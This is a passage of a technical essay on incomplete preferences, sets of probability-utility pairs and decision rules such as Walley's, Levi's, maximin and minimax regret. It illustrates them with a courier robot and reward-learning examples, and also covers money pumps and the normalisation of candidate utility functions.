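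Someone with incomplete preferences may have few preferences between fixed prizes, so the axiom may have little to carry from state to state. Nau's stronger version also carries over preferences that appear only when the fixed prizes are mixed into some other comparison. Under this version, the representing set consists of the pairs that fit and their weighted averages.

Even then, choices alone can't fully separate beliefs from values. An owner who bets as if the north road were open with probability 0.8 might believe that and care equally about punctuality whether or not it is open, or might think the chance is 0.5 and care four times as much about punctuality when it is open. Nau calls the usual assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state ultimately arbitrary and untestable.

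### Why two pairs have no average

Suppose the courier business has two owners, who agree that a punctual delivery is worth 1 and no delivery 0. Ana thinks the north road is open with probability 0.8 and gives a late delivery a utility of 0.2. Ben has these numbers the other way round, 0.2 for the road and 0.8 for a late delivery. Multiplying probabilities by utilities gives each owner's w, which we can then average:

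| | North open, punctual | South open, punctual | North open, late | South open, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The average gives each road a 0.5 probability of being open. Dividing by that probability gives a late delivery a utility of 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.32 when the north road is open and 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68 when the south road is open. No single pair fits the average, because a pair has only one utility for a late delivery. Ana and Ben both think this utility doesn't depend on which road is open, but in their average it is more than twice as high when the south road is open.

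Other weights don't help. Put weight t on Ana and 1 − t on Ben, and write p and u for each owner's probability and utility. For the mixture to be a pair, its number for "north open, late" would have to equal the mixed probability times the mixed utility. The difference between the two is

t(1 − t)(p_Ana − p_Ben)(u_Ana − u_Ben)

This is zero only if one owner has all the weight, or if the owners agree about the probability or the utility. A set of probability-utility pairs is therefore not convex in general, but a set of utilities with a single fixed probability distribution can be. Seidenfeld and colleagues accept convexity as a convenience when either the probabilities or the utilities are fully determinate. A Bayesian reward learner can average reward functions into one mean reward because the calculation holds the probabilities in the world fixed.

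Averaging the probabilities and the utilities separately can also contradict an agent's preferences. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe an agent who states a few preferences involving three states and a middling prize, then learns that the third state is false. One probability-utility pair that fits the stated preferences has a probability of 0.415 for the first state and a utility of 0.293 for the prize. Another has a probability of 0.455 and a utility of 0.379. Their midpoint, 0.435 and 0.336, contradicts those preferences.

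Adding the averages of w does no harm when we compare two options at a time. If one option scores at least as high as another for both Ana and Ben, it also does so under any weighted average of Ana's and Ben's w. The averages become a problem when someone treats one as a set of beliefs and values that a person could hold.

### Two Bayesians who can't compromise

Now suppose that Ana and Ben want to give the robot one probability and one utility function, and ask only that it respect every preference they share. Splitting both differences gives 0.5 for the north road and 0.5 for a late delivery. Consider two options:

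- X: a 20% chance of a punctual delivery, whichever road is open, and otherwise no delivery.
- Y: a late delivery if the north road is open, and otherwise no delivery.

X is worth 0.2 to both owners. Y is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to Ana and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to Ben, so both prefer X. But Y is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the robot, so it chooses Y against both owners' preferences.

No other compromise avoids this problem. Seidenfeld and colleagues restate their 1989 theorem about two Bayesians who differ in both beliefs and values but rank at least two prizes the same way. The only probability-utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are the two they started with. This is because any w in the formula above that respects every shared preference must be a weighted average of Ana's and Ben's, and such an average corresponds to a single probability-utility pair only when one of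 them has all the weight. If the robot must also prefer an option whenever one owner prefers it and the other is indifferent, even adopting one owner's pair fails.

One might let the robot's utilities vary by state, as the average does. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, find that when such utilities are identifiable, meaning that one can still tell them apart from beliefs, a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

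The more promising objection is that some agreements shouldn't count. Ana rejects Y because she thinks a late delivery is nearly worthless, and Ben rejects it because he thinks the north road is probably closed. Each thinks the other's reason is mistaken, so their agreement looks like a coincidence. Isaac Levi proposed limiting the requirement to respect shared preferences, which would allow compromises, but Seidenfeld and colleagues were unwilling to limit it. A robot that keeps both pairs avoids the dispute. It picks X over Y and reports any disagreement between the owners.

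### Does rationality require completeness?

The simplest argument for completeness is that people have to choose, and their choices show what they prefer. Nau considers a version of this argument in his three-state example. The axioms rule out preferring a sure utility of 0.54 to the gamble, so it seems that they should also rule out choosing the sure utility. He answers that, without completeness, a person should choose a preferred option if there is one, but may also choose an option without preferring it. His answer seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who learns values from behaviour, because a recorded choice may not reflect a preference.

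Another argument for using a single utility function is that completing a person's preferences does no harm. In the 2002 draft, Dubra and colleagues prove that any preferences satisfying their axioms have a single utility function of Aumann's kind, which agrees with all of those preferences. Maximising this function always leads to an undominated option. It also gives an answer in every case, and it may protect the agent from losing money through a sequence of trades. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise utility functions but grant that they are useful because they are compact, while a long list of separate comparisons gives little guidance in new situations.

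These are good reasons for an agent to use some complete ranking when it has to act. They don't show that the person already has one, or which of the many possible completions to use. For the courier's owner, v = 0.46 and v = 0.69 both agree with every stated preference, but they lead to opposite choices about the lottery with x = 0.6. Completing the preferences also hides from the owner that the robot, or its designer, chose the value of v.

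Completeness describes people's preferences poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences. They suggest that people evaluate options by several separate values and then weigh those values against each other where they can, which leaves some options unranked. A committee that prefers one policy to another only when every member does will also usually have incomplete preferences, even if each member's are complete.

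### Unknown values and unfinished values

If one option beats another under every utility function in the class, the robot shouldn't choose the worse one. This holds whether the person has definite values that nobody has fully measured or values that are themselves incomplete. In the first case, the true utility function is in the class and ranks the worse option lower, and in the second, the person has no single utility function but still prefers the better option.

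Other conclusions require people to have definite values. If they don't, a posterior over the candidate utility functions has no meaning, and Insua can't appeal to the true utilities to justify requiring potential optimality, which means being best under at least one member of the class. An undominated option that fails this requirement may then be acceptable.

The two cases also differ in which utility functions belong in the class. Suppose the booking program knows that a month in Bangkok is worth either 0.5 or 0.9 to the traveller. If her values are definite, 0.7 is not a possible value, and an answer that rules out 0.9 shows that the value is 0.5. If her values are incomplete, the functions with 0.5 and 0.9 together represent the same preferences as the full set of functions with values from 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.7 is as good a description as either.

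Not knowing someone's utility function is not evidence that she lacks one. A program that had learned everything about her could justifiably remain undecided only if her values were incomplete.

### Impossibility theorems and uncertain objectives

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ranking of outcomes at all. He relies on theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four plausible conditions. Here is how they conflict, with invented welfare levels:

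1. Start with a population P in which everyone has an excellent life, at welfare 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people with lives barely worth living, at welfare 1. The new population, Q, is no worse than P, since everyone who was there is better off and the added lives are worth living.
2. Let R have as many people as Q, all at welfare 2. If the added group is large enough, R is at least as good as Q, because it is equal and most people are better off.
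3. Let S have as many people as R, all at welfare 3. S is better than R, since both are equal and everyone in S is better off.
4. P is at least as good as S, because some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living.

By transitivity, the last three steps imply that P is better than Q, but by the first step, Q is no worse than P. Any complete ranking must therefore violate at least one condition. Eckersley adds that learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a utility function.

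Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain, either with a partial ranking or with a probability distribution over complete rankings. A partial ranking can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. It must leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three of them together imply the opposite of the fourth. With a probability distribution, each complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. For a cycle of n + 1 conditions, his bound is 1/(n + 1).

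The best reply is that the theorem shows only that at least one of the four conditions is false, which doesn't imply that the correct ranking has gaps. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for instance, rejects the fourth condition and accepts that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Partial rankings don't satisfy all four conditions either, since leaving two populations unranked is not the same as judging one at least as good as the other.

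Eckersley anticipates this reply and answers that building any one of these solutions into a machine would be irresponsible while people remain so uncertain and divided about which is right. This is a strong argument for caution, and it supports keeping several candidate rankings because we don't know which is correct, but it doesn't settle whether human values are incomplete.

An agent that keeps several candidate utility functions still needs a way to choose an action. Eckersley calls this the largest difficulty for partial rankings, and lists as options doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action. He concedes that any decision rule based on probabilities will sometimes violate the conditions. He conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide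 range of objectives. Uncertainty alone can't ensure this, because an agent that averages its candidate utility functions and has nothing more to learn acts as if it were certain.

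## Rules that reject some options and leave the rest

An agent with a whole class of utility functions can still rule out some options, using either of two standard rules. The statistician Peter Walley's rule keeps every undominated option, while the philosopher Isaac Levi's keeps only the potentially optimal ones.

In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) describe the class as a committee of experts, each with one probability distribution. Levi's rule keeps an option if some expert ranks it top. Walley's rule keeps it if, for each rival, some expert supports it against that rival, and the expert may differ from one rival to the next. Authors treat ties differently. If we discard an option only when every expert rates the same rival strictly better, then every option that passes Levi's rule also passes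 Walley's.

### A policy that is never best

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare the rules using three gambles, f, g and h. Their numbers also work for reward learning. Suppose feedback has left two candidate reward functions, and the evidence puts the probability that the first is correct, w, between 0.25 and 0.75. Policy f returns 1 under the first candidate and 0 under the second. Policy g does the reverse, and h returns 0.4 under both. Here are the expected returns, along with those of a fair coin toss between f and g:

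| Policy | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| g | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between f and g | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the coin toss isn't available, Walley's rule keeps all three policies, because h beats f when w is below 0.4 and beats g when w is above 0.6. Levi's rule rejects h, because either f or g has an expected return of at least 0.5 whatever w is. Maximin, which ranks policies by their worst case, would choose h. One of the six bets on a coin that Troffaes compares is similar to h, paying 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Walley's rule keeps this bet because no other bet dominates it, but Levi's rejects it because there is always another with an expected payoff of at least 2.4.

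The coin toss seems to settle the disagreement in Levi's favour. Its expected return is 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 for every w, so it dominates h, and Walley's rule also rejects h if the agent can toss a coin.

This preference is odd because the agent ends up with f or g however the coin lands, and it prefers neither to h. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends a principle that forbids such preferences. Roughly, we should prefer lottery X to lottery Y only if we prefer some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. The paper proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. It suggests giving up independence, one of the axioms behind sets of utility functions.

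However, keeping h could mean giving up transitivity. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* considers a related principle, that we shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than its rival. In this sense h never does worse than the toss, since neither f nor g is preferable to it. The paper argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences that obeys the principle must violate transitivity. Rejecting h seems better than that, because the toss returns more on average whatever w is.

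### When the two rules agree

Walley proved that the two rules keep the same options if the set of options is convex and the class is convex and closed. The set of options is convex if the agent can also choose any random mixture of them. The class is convex if it contains all weighted averages of its members, and closed if it contains its own boundary.

We can see why by imagining an opponent who chooses w to minimize the agent's advantage over h. If h is never best, the agent has a reply with a positive advantage for any w. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that the agent can do equally well by choosing first. So some mixture, which in the example is the coin toss, has a positive advantage for every w and therefore dominates h.

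The class isn't convex in one case that matters for reward learning. Suppose the agent has the same two candidate reward functions but no probabilities for them, so the class contains only those two functions, and that a third policy, k, returns 0.6 under both. Policy f is best under one candidate and g under the other, so k is never best. But no mixture of f and g dominates k, because any such mixture's two returns add up to 1 and k's add up to 1.2. Walley's rule therefore keeps k and Levi's rejects it, even if the agent can randomize between policies. The rules can also disagree about a class of probability-utility pairs such as Ana's and Ben's, which isn't convex either.

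Rejecting k seems wrong because k falls short of the best policy by at most 0.4, while f or g could fall short by 1. Insua justified potential optimality by appealing to the true utilities, but the agent doesn't know them. If we add all weighted averages of the two candidates to the class, k becomes potentially optimal, because it is best when the weight on the first candidate is between 0.4 and 0.6. A designer who uses Levi's rule should therefore apply it to the possible weights on the candidates, not only to the candidates themselves.

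As with Ana and Ben, adding the averages doesn't change how any two options compare, so Walley's rule treats the two classes alike. Asking a person to choose between two options at a time can't distinguish the classes either, but asking them to choose among f, g and k can.

Pairwise comparisons can fail to distinguish even two convex classes. Schervish and colleagues describe a gamble that ties for best at one probability distribution, on the edge of the class, and is worse than some other option at every other distribution. The gamble is potentially optimal if and only if the class includes that distribution. But Walley's rule keeps the gamble either way, even if the agent can mix its other options. This probably matters little in practice, because it is hard to imagine evidence that would show whether a single point on the edge belonged in the class.

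### Computing with partial preferences

When only the probabilities are uncertain, Levi's rule takes less computation than Walley's, because it needs one linear program per option. Walley's rule compares options in pairs, which can require up to n² − n optimisation problems for n options (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010, *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*).

People often can't give even a range for a utility. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, instead let a person state that one outcome is at least as good as another, or that one change of outcome improves things at least as much as another. The class then contains every utility function that agrees with all the statements.

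A linear program checks whether the statements are consistent. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, requires every strict statement to hold by a margin of at least ε, and maximizes ε. If the largest ε is positive, at least one utility function fits the statements. Otherwise the statements contradict each other.

To test whether option X is at least as good as option Y throughout the class, we take each extreme point π of the probability class in turn and find the smallest possible value of

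Σ u(c) [π(X leads to c) − π(Y leads to c)]

where the sum runs over all outcomes c, and u can be any utility function that fits the statements. This is X's lead over Y in expected utility. If the smallest value is never negative, X is at least as good as Y for every combination of utility function and probability distribution.

In one of their examples there are four outcomes, which we can call best, good, fair and bad. The person also says that going from fair to best is a bigger improvement than going from bad to good. There are two states, and state 1 has a probability of at most 0.5. Option X leads to the bad outcome in state 1 and the best in state 2, while option Y leads to the good outcome in state 1 and the fair one in state 2. At the extreme points, state 1 has a probability of 0 or 0.5:

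- At 0, X leads by u(best) − u(fair), which is positive.
- At 0.5, X leads by half of [u(best) − u(fair)] − [u(good) − u(bad)], which is positive because of what the person said about improvements.

So X dominates Y, although nobody has put a number on any outcome.

The method becomes slow if the probability class has many extreme points, and for some classes their number can grow as fast as the factorial of the number of states. It also tests only for dominance. Testing for potential optimality still involves products of unknown probabilities and utilities. Jansen and colleagues do provide a linear program for the more demanding test of whether a single utility function makes an option best under every distribution in the class.

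### Trading down

Both rules can lead to a dominated option when choices come in sequence. Suppose the courier robot plans to take the north road, and a dispatcher offers to let it switch to the south road. Neither road dominates the other, so the robot may accept. The dispatcher then offers to let it switch from south to delayed north. Neither of these dominates the other either, so the robot may switch again. It would then take delayed north, which is worse than north under every reward function in the class.

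Levi's rule would reject delayed north if all the options were available at once. It doesn't help here because, with only two options, an option is undominated exactly when it is potentially optimal. The coin toss has a similar weakness. After the coin lands, the agent holds f or g and may exchange it for h, which replaces an expected return of 0.5 with a return of 0.4.

Philosophers call sequences like this money pumps, because an exploiter could get the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses them to argue that rationality requires complete preferences. He accepts that the simple version is a poor way to exploit anyone. The robot's preferences permit both switches but don't require them, so it might stop at south. If it knows both offers are coming, it can also refuse the first, since accepting might leave it with delayed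 north and can't lead to anything it prefers to north.

Gustafsson then constructs a pump that exploits this caution. In a courier version, the robot starts with north and knows that it will receive up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the sequence, and refusing all four leaves it with north for free:

1. Keep north and pay a small fee.
2. Keep north and pay double the fee.
3. Switch to south for free.
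4. Switch to south and pay a small fee.

The robot reasons backwards. At offer 4, neither north nor south with a fee dominates the other, so it might accept. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave it with south and a fee, and can't lead to anything it prefers to free south, so a cautious robot accepts. At offer 2, it is effectively choosing between north with a double fee and free south, and might take either. At offer 1, refusing might cost it the double fee and can't lead to anything it prefers to north with a single fee, so it pays the single fee, although it could have kept north for free.

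This argument assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available. One reply is to drop the assumption and let the agent remember what it has turned down. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes this in response to claims that advanced AI agents must end up maximising expected utility. His agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already rejected. After giving up north for south, it would refuse delayed north. In the longer sequence, it could safely refuse offer 3, because it would then also refuse to pay for south at offer 4.

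Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as they are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and plans for them. Such an agent enters a later choice only if at least one option there is no worse than anything it gave up, and the policy always leaves that option open. The policy also never rules out an option and leaves only worse ones, because if an option is worse than something the agent gave up, then by transitivity anything worse than that option is too.

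Relying on memory has drawbacks, though. Two robots with the same beliefs, values and options may have to act differently because one of them turned down north an hour ago. Gustafsson thinks that north is by then a sunk cost and should make no difference. The policy also gives no guidance after some surprises. Suppose the robot gives up north for south, and the dispatcher then unexpectedly withdraws south, leaving only delayed north and no delivery. The policy forbids both options because they are worse than north, which the robot gave up.

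Incomplete preferences leave an agent more exposed to surprises, although Thornley would blame any loss from a surprise on the agent's ignorance and not on its preferences. A robot with exact values for p and v would never switch from north to south to delayed north, even if it didn't know what was coming. It would switch to south only if south was at least as good as north, and then south would be better than delayed north.

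Another reply is to have the agent compare whole plans, as Petersen (2023) does in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The robot can plan to keep north, switch once or switch twice. Keeping north dominates switching twice, so the robot plans either to keep north or to switch once. Later, it excludes any plan that another plan dominated at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a dominated plan, even when chance affects the outcome. The proofs use exact probabilities, so they cover incomplete values but not a class of probabilities.

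Comparing whole plans can require a lot of computation. Jaffray (2013) notes in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* that agents who depart from expected utility and stick to a plan have to give up dynamic programming, the standard shortcut of solving the last choices first and working backwards. Walley's and Levi's rules are an exception. Kikuti and colleagues report that an agent using them can discard rejected partial plans at each later choice, then compare what remains, and be left with the same plans as if it had compared everything at the start. The number of remaining combinations can still grow quickly. If chance might lead to any of three later decisions, and two partial plans survive at each, the agent has eight combinations to compare. The robot also has to stick to its plan, because if it reconsidered the choice between south and delayed north, it could take either.

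A comment in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that planning gives up too much, because once the agent has chosen a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that several plans were permissible at the start, and that following one of them doesn't change this. His example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone for the water. This is a good answer about the agent's preferences, but someone who sees only the walk can't tell this mule from one that prefers hay.

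Money pumps are therefore a stronger reason to give such an agent a memory or a plan than to make its preferences complete, which would mean inventing values that its owner never expressed.

### Choosing among the survivors

The robot still has to choose between north, south and the detour. It could pick one arbitrarily, but passing either rule is only a weak reason to choose an option. North, for example, is best under some reward functions in the class but far worse than the detour under others.

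One response to the committee example is to measure how much of the class supports each option. Jansen and colleagues score each option by the largest distance between two distributions under which it is best. If w could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, f would be best from 0.5 to 0.8 and score 0.3, and g would be best from 0.3 to 0.5 and score 0.2, so this score would favour f. With more than two states, an option can score highly even if the region where it is best is long and thin, so a further measure uses the size of the largest shape of a fixed kind that fits inside that region.

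They also propose a compromise between Walley's rule and Levi's, in which different distributions may justify an option against different rivals only if those distributions are close together. Policy h does at least as well as f only if w is at most 0.4, and at least as well as g only if w is at least 0.6, so it survives only if the rule allows values of w that are 0.2 apart.

Measures like these depend heavily on where the class's boundaries are set. In the rectangle of possible values for the courier's p and v, the detour is best on 47% of the area, south on 40% and north on 13%. If the owner had capped v at 0.6 instead of 0.7, south would be best on 56% and the detour on only 22%. Comparing areas also treats every point in the rectangle as equally important, much as a uniform prior would, and ignores how far an option falls short where it isn't best.

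Levi instead adds a second stage. After discarding everything that isn't potentially optimal, he chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, such as each option's worst case. The order of the stages matters because a worst-case rule on its own would choose h over f and g, but Levi has already rejected h. The remaining options, f and g, tie with a worst case of 0.25. If the agent can toss a coin, the toss is potentially optimal too, because it ties with f and g at w = 0.5. Its worst case is 0.5, so Levi's second stage selects it.

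## Worst-case rules and their dependence on scale

Levi uses the worst case only to choose among options that have already passed another test. A worst-case rule can also be used alone, because it ranks every option and leaves only ties undecided. The best-known such rules are maximin and minimax regret. Both compare numbers across the members of a class, which is harmless if the members are probability distributions but a serious problem if they are utility functions.

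### Maximin

Maximin picks the option with the highest worst-case expected utility. For the courier robot, the north road could be worth as little as 0.3, the south road 0.4 and the detour 0.45, so the robot takes the detour.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the worst-case rule for cases where nothing is known about the probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, extended it to a class of probabilities and gave it axioms. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability distribution explains this, because it would have to give both colours in the second urn a probability below a half. Someone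 who judges each bet by the worst mixture in a range would choose this way.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person follows maximin, with one utility function and a closed, convex class of probabilities, if and only if her preferences satisfy these axioms:

- She can rank any two options, and her rankings are transitive.
- Mixing two options with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change their ranking, as long as the third has the same result in every state.
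- Her preferences don't jump when the proportions in a mixture change very slightly.
- An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- If she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

Maximin keeps completeness and weakens independence, whereas theories that use a set of utility functions give up completeness and keep independence. Maximin applies independence only to mixtures with a sure thing, because other mixtures can provide a hedge. If an urn holds an unknown mix of red and black balls, a bet on either color might be hopeless, but tossing a coin to choose the color gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. Full independence would make the coin toss no better than either bet.

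The courier can hedge with a fair coin toss between the roads, which is worth 0.5 for every p, like the earlier toss between policies f and g. That beats the detour's guarantee of 0.45, so maximin prefers the toss if the robot can randomize. No other mixture guarantees more, because no option is worth more than 0.5 when p = 0.5 and v = 0.45.

The robot acts like a Bayesian who is sure of those two numbers. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, recommend inspecting such worst-case probabilities but warn against treating them as beliefs, since they depend on the utility function and the options. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, point out that the worst-case solution often matches the Bayesian solution for the most spread-out prior in the class, which few people would call pessimistic.

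### Minimax regret

Maximin can accept a large loss in one state for a small gain in another. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives an example in which one option yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, while another yields 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second option, which yields 1 more in the first state but 10 less in the second.

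Leonard Savage's alternative, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same state. Here the first option's largest regret is 1 and the second's is 10, so the rule picks the first. If the second option's value of 10 were 19.5 instead, its largest regret would be 0.5, and the two rules would agree.

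These are the courier's regrets at the corners of its class. As with dominance, checking the corners is enough to find the maximum regret, because regret is the largest of several differences in expected utility and each difference is largest at a corner.

| p | v | North | South | Detour | Coin toss between roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
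| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Largest regret | | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Under minimax regret, as under maximin, the robot takes the detour if it has no coin and tosses the coin if it has one. The two rules differ if the robot can randomise with any odds. Under maximin it still uses the even toss, but under minimax regret it goes north with probability 2/15, goes south with probability 7/15 and takes the detour with probability 6/15, which reduces the largest regret to about 0.15.

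### Candidates without a common scale

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem uses the same utility function with every probability distribution in the class. Changing that function's zero or unit changes every worst case in the same way, so the ranking of options does not change. In a class of utility functions, each member has its own zero and unit, and the person's preferences don't determine how these relate across members.

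To show how much scale matters, the table gives the returns of policies f, g and h under two candidate reward functions, then under two rescaled versions.

| Policy | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 2 plus 5 | Candidate 1 times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 4 |

With the original numbers, h is the best choice under both rules. Its worst-case value is 0.4, against 0 for the others, and its largest regret is 0.6, against 1 for the others.

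Adding 5 to every return under candidate 2 changes the worst cases to 1 for f, 0 for g and 0.4 for h, so maximin switches to f. Every return under candidate 2 is now higher than every return under candidate 1, so maximin picks whichever option has the highest return under candidate 1. Minimax regret still picks h, because the 5 cancels when we subtract one return under candidate 2 from another.

Multiplying candidate 1 by 10 instead leaves maximin's choice at h, although some other changes of unit would alter it. The largest regrets become 1 for f, 10 for g and 6 for h, so minimax regret switches to f. Neither change affects how either candidate ranks lotteries.

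Puppe and Schlag find a similar problem with states of the world. The usual axioms for maximin and minimax regret include symmetry, the requirement that the labels on the states don't matter. Symmetry constrains a rule only if the same payoff could occur in different states. If every payoff in a recession is below every payoff in a boom, a rule that ignores the recession entirely also satisfies the axioms for maximin. They show that minimax regret also needs payoffs to be comparable across states, which is less obvious because the rule uses only payoff differences within a state. The problem is worse for candidate reward functions, because whether two candidates' ranges overlap depends on where someone chose to set their zeros.

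Neither change affects dominance. If one policy returns at least as much as another under each candidate, it still does after we rescale either candidate. This holds only when the candidates have no weights. Suppose the weight on candidate 1 is between 0.25 and 0.75. A policy that returns 1 and 0 under the two candidates then dominates one that returns 0.1 and 0.2, because its weighted average return is higher at every weight in that range. If we multiply candidate 2 by 10, it no longer dominates.

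Averaging also depends on the scale of each candidate. With equal weights, f and g average 0.5 and h averages 0.4. If we multiply candidate 1 by 10, the averages become 5 for f, 0.5 for g and 2.2 for h, so f, which had tied with g, now leads by a wide margin. Adding a constant to one candidate doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts every policy's average equally. Like minimax regret, averaging needs common units but not a common zero, so a designer who replaces a worst-case rule with a posterior mean still has to choose the units.

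This problem also arises under moral uncertainty, where an agent divides its confidence between moral theories. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares it to finding exchange rates between currencies, because the theories don't specify how to convert their units. One theory might value the total well-being in a population and another the average. If we treated their units as equal, the average would count for almost nothing in most choices, because raising the average by one unit in a population of a billion raises the total by a billion.

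The courier's results also depend on its owner's choice to give a punctual delivery a utility of 1 and no delivery 0. Suppose the owner had instead given a *late* delivery a utility of 1 and kept no delivery at 0. The owner's preferences would be the same, but a punctual delivery would now be worth 1/v, which is between about 1.4 and 2.2. The detour would be worth exactly 1 and the coin toss 0.5/v, which could be as low as 0.71, so maximin would now prefer the detour to the toss. If the robot had no coin, the largest regrets would be 0.89 for north, 0.56 for the detour and 0.44 for south, so minimax regret would send it south. Fixing the utilities of two outcomes amounts to assuming that the gap between them matters equally under every candidate, and different pairs of outcomes give different assumptions.

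### Scaling by range or by variance

One repair sets each candidate's scale by a statistical property of that candidate. The simplest version gives each candidate's best option a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, trace this range method to work on comparing utility between people and to Ted Lockhart's proposal for moral theories. They also report the standard complaint, citing Amartya Sen, who noted that other systems are just as symmetric, such as giving the worst option 0 and making all the values add up to 1, and Andrew Sepielli, who asked why we should equalise the highest and lowest values instead of, say, the highest value and the mean.

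Their own proposal is to give every candidate the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread around their mean. The argument rests on the idea that each theory should have an equal say, which they formalise in two ways. Reasonable axioms lead to variance under both formalisations but to the range method under only one, so they tentatively prefer variance.

Normalizing by variance handles extreme values better than normalizing by range. Suppose a candidate reward function gives 50 policies a return of 1 and another 50 a return of 0. Lowering one of the zeros to −9 increases the range from 1 to 10, so the range method shrinks every other difference to a tenth of its size. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, grows from 0.5 to about 1.07, so the variance method shrinks the other differences by roughly half.

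Variance, however, depends on how we list the options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, includes "cloning indifference" among its tests for such methods. Suppose three policies return 1, 0 and 0 under one candidate and 0, 1 and 0 under another. If we rescale the candidates to equal variance and weight them equally, the first two policies tie. If we add an identical copy of the first policy to the list, the standard deviations before rescaling become 0.5 and 0.43, and the second policy wins. The copy does not affect the range method. For a robot with a continuum of slightly different policies, it is hard to say which list is right.

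The choice of options used to set the scale also matters. If we rescale the candidates separately for each decision, then in any choice between two options, every candidate that isn't indifferent has the same size gap between the options. Averaging then becomes a weighted vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose three equally likely candidates rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method that rescales separately for each decision can produce such cycles.

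Gustafsson finds another fault by imagining an agent who has equal confidence in two moral theories and expects news that will raise its confidence in one of them to, say, 60%. The agent will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 by the theory the news favours and 1 by the other, and a safe option worth 4 by both. Following the more credible theory means always taking the risky option. Whichever theory is true, the news has a 60% chance of favouring it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always playing safe is worth 4. Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to variance normalisation. Rescaling within each menu of two also leads the agent to take the risky option, because it makes the more credible theory's gain of 1 count as much as the other's loss of 3.

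Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to set the scale across all the decisions an agent might face, which would keep the 3 larger than the 1 here. But they weight each decision by the prior probability of facing it. An analyst who used a class of utility functions to avoid an arbitrary prior would therefore still need a prior over decisions before applying either worst-case rule.

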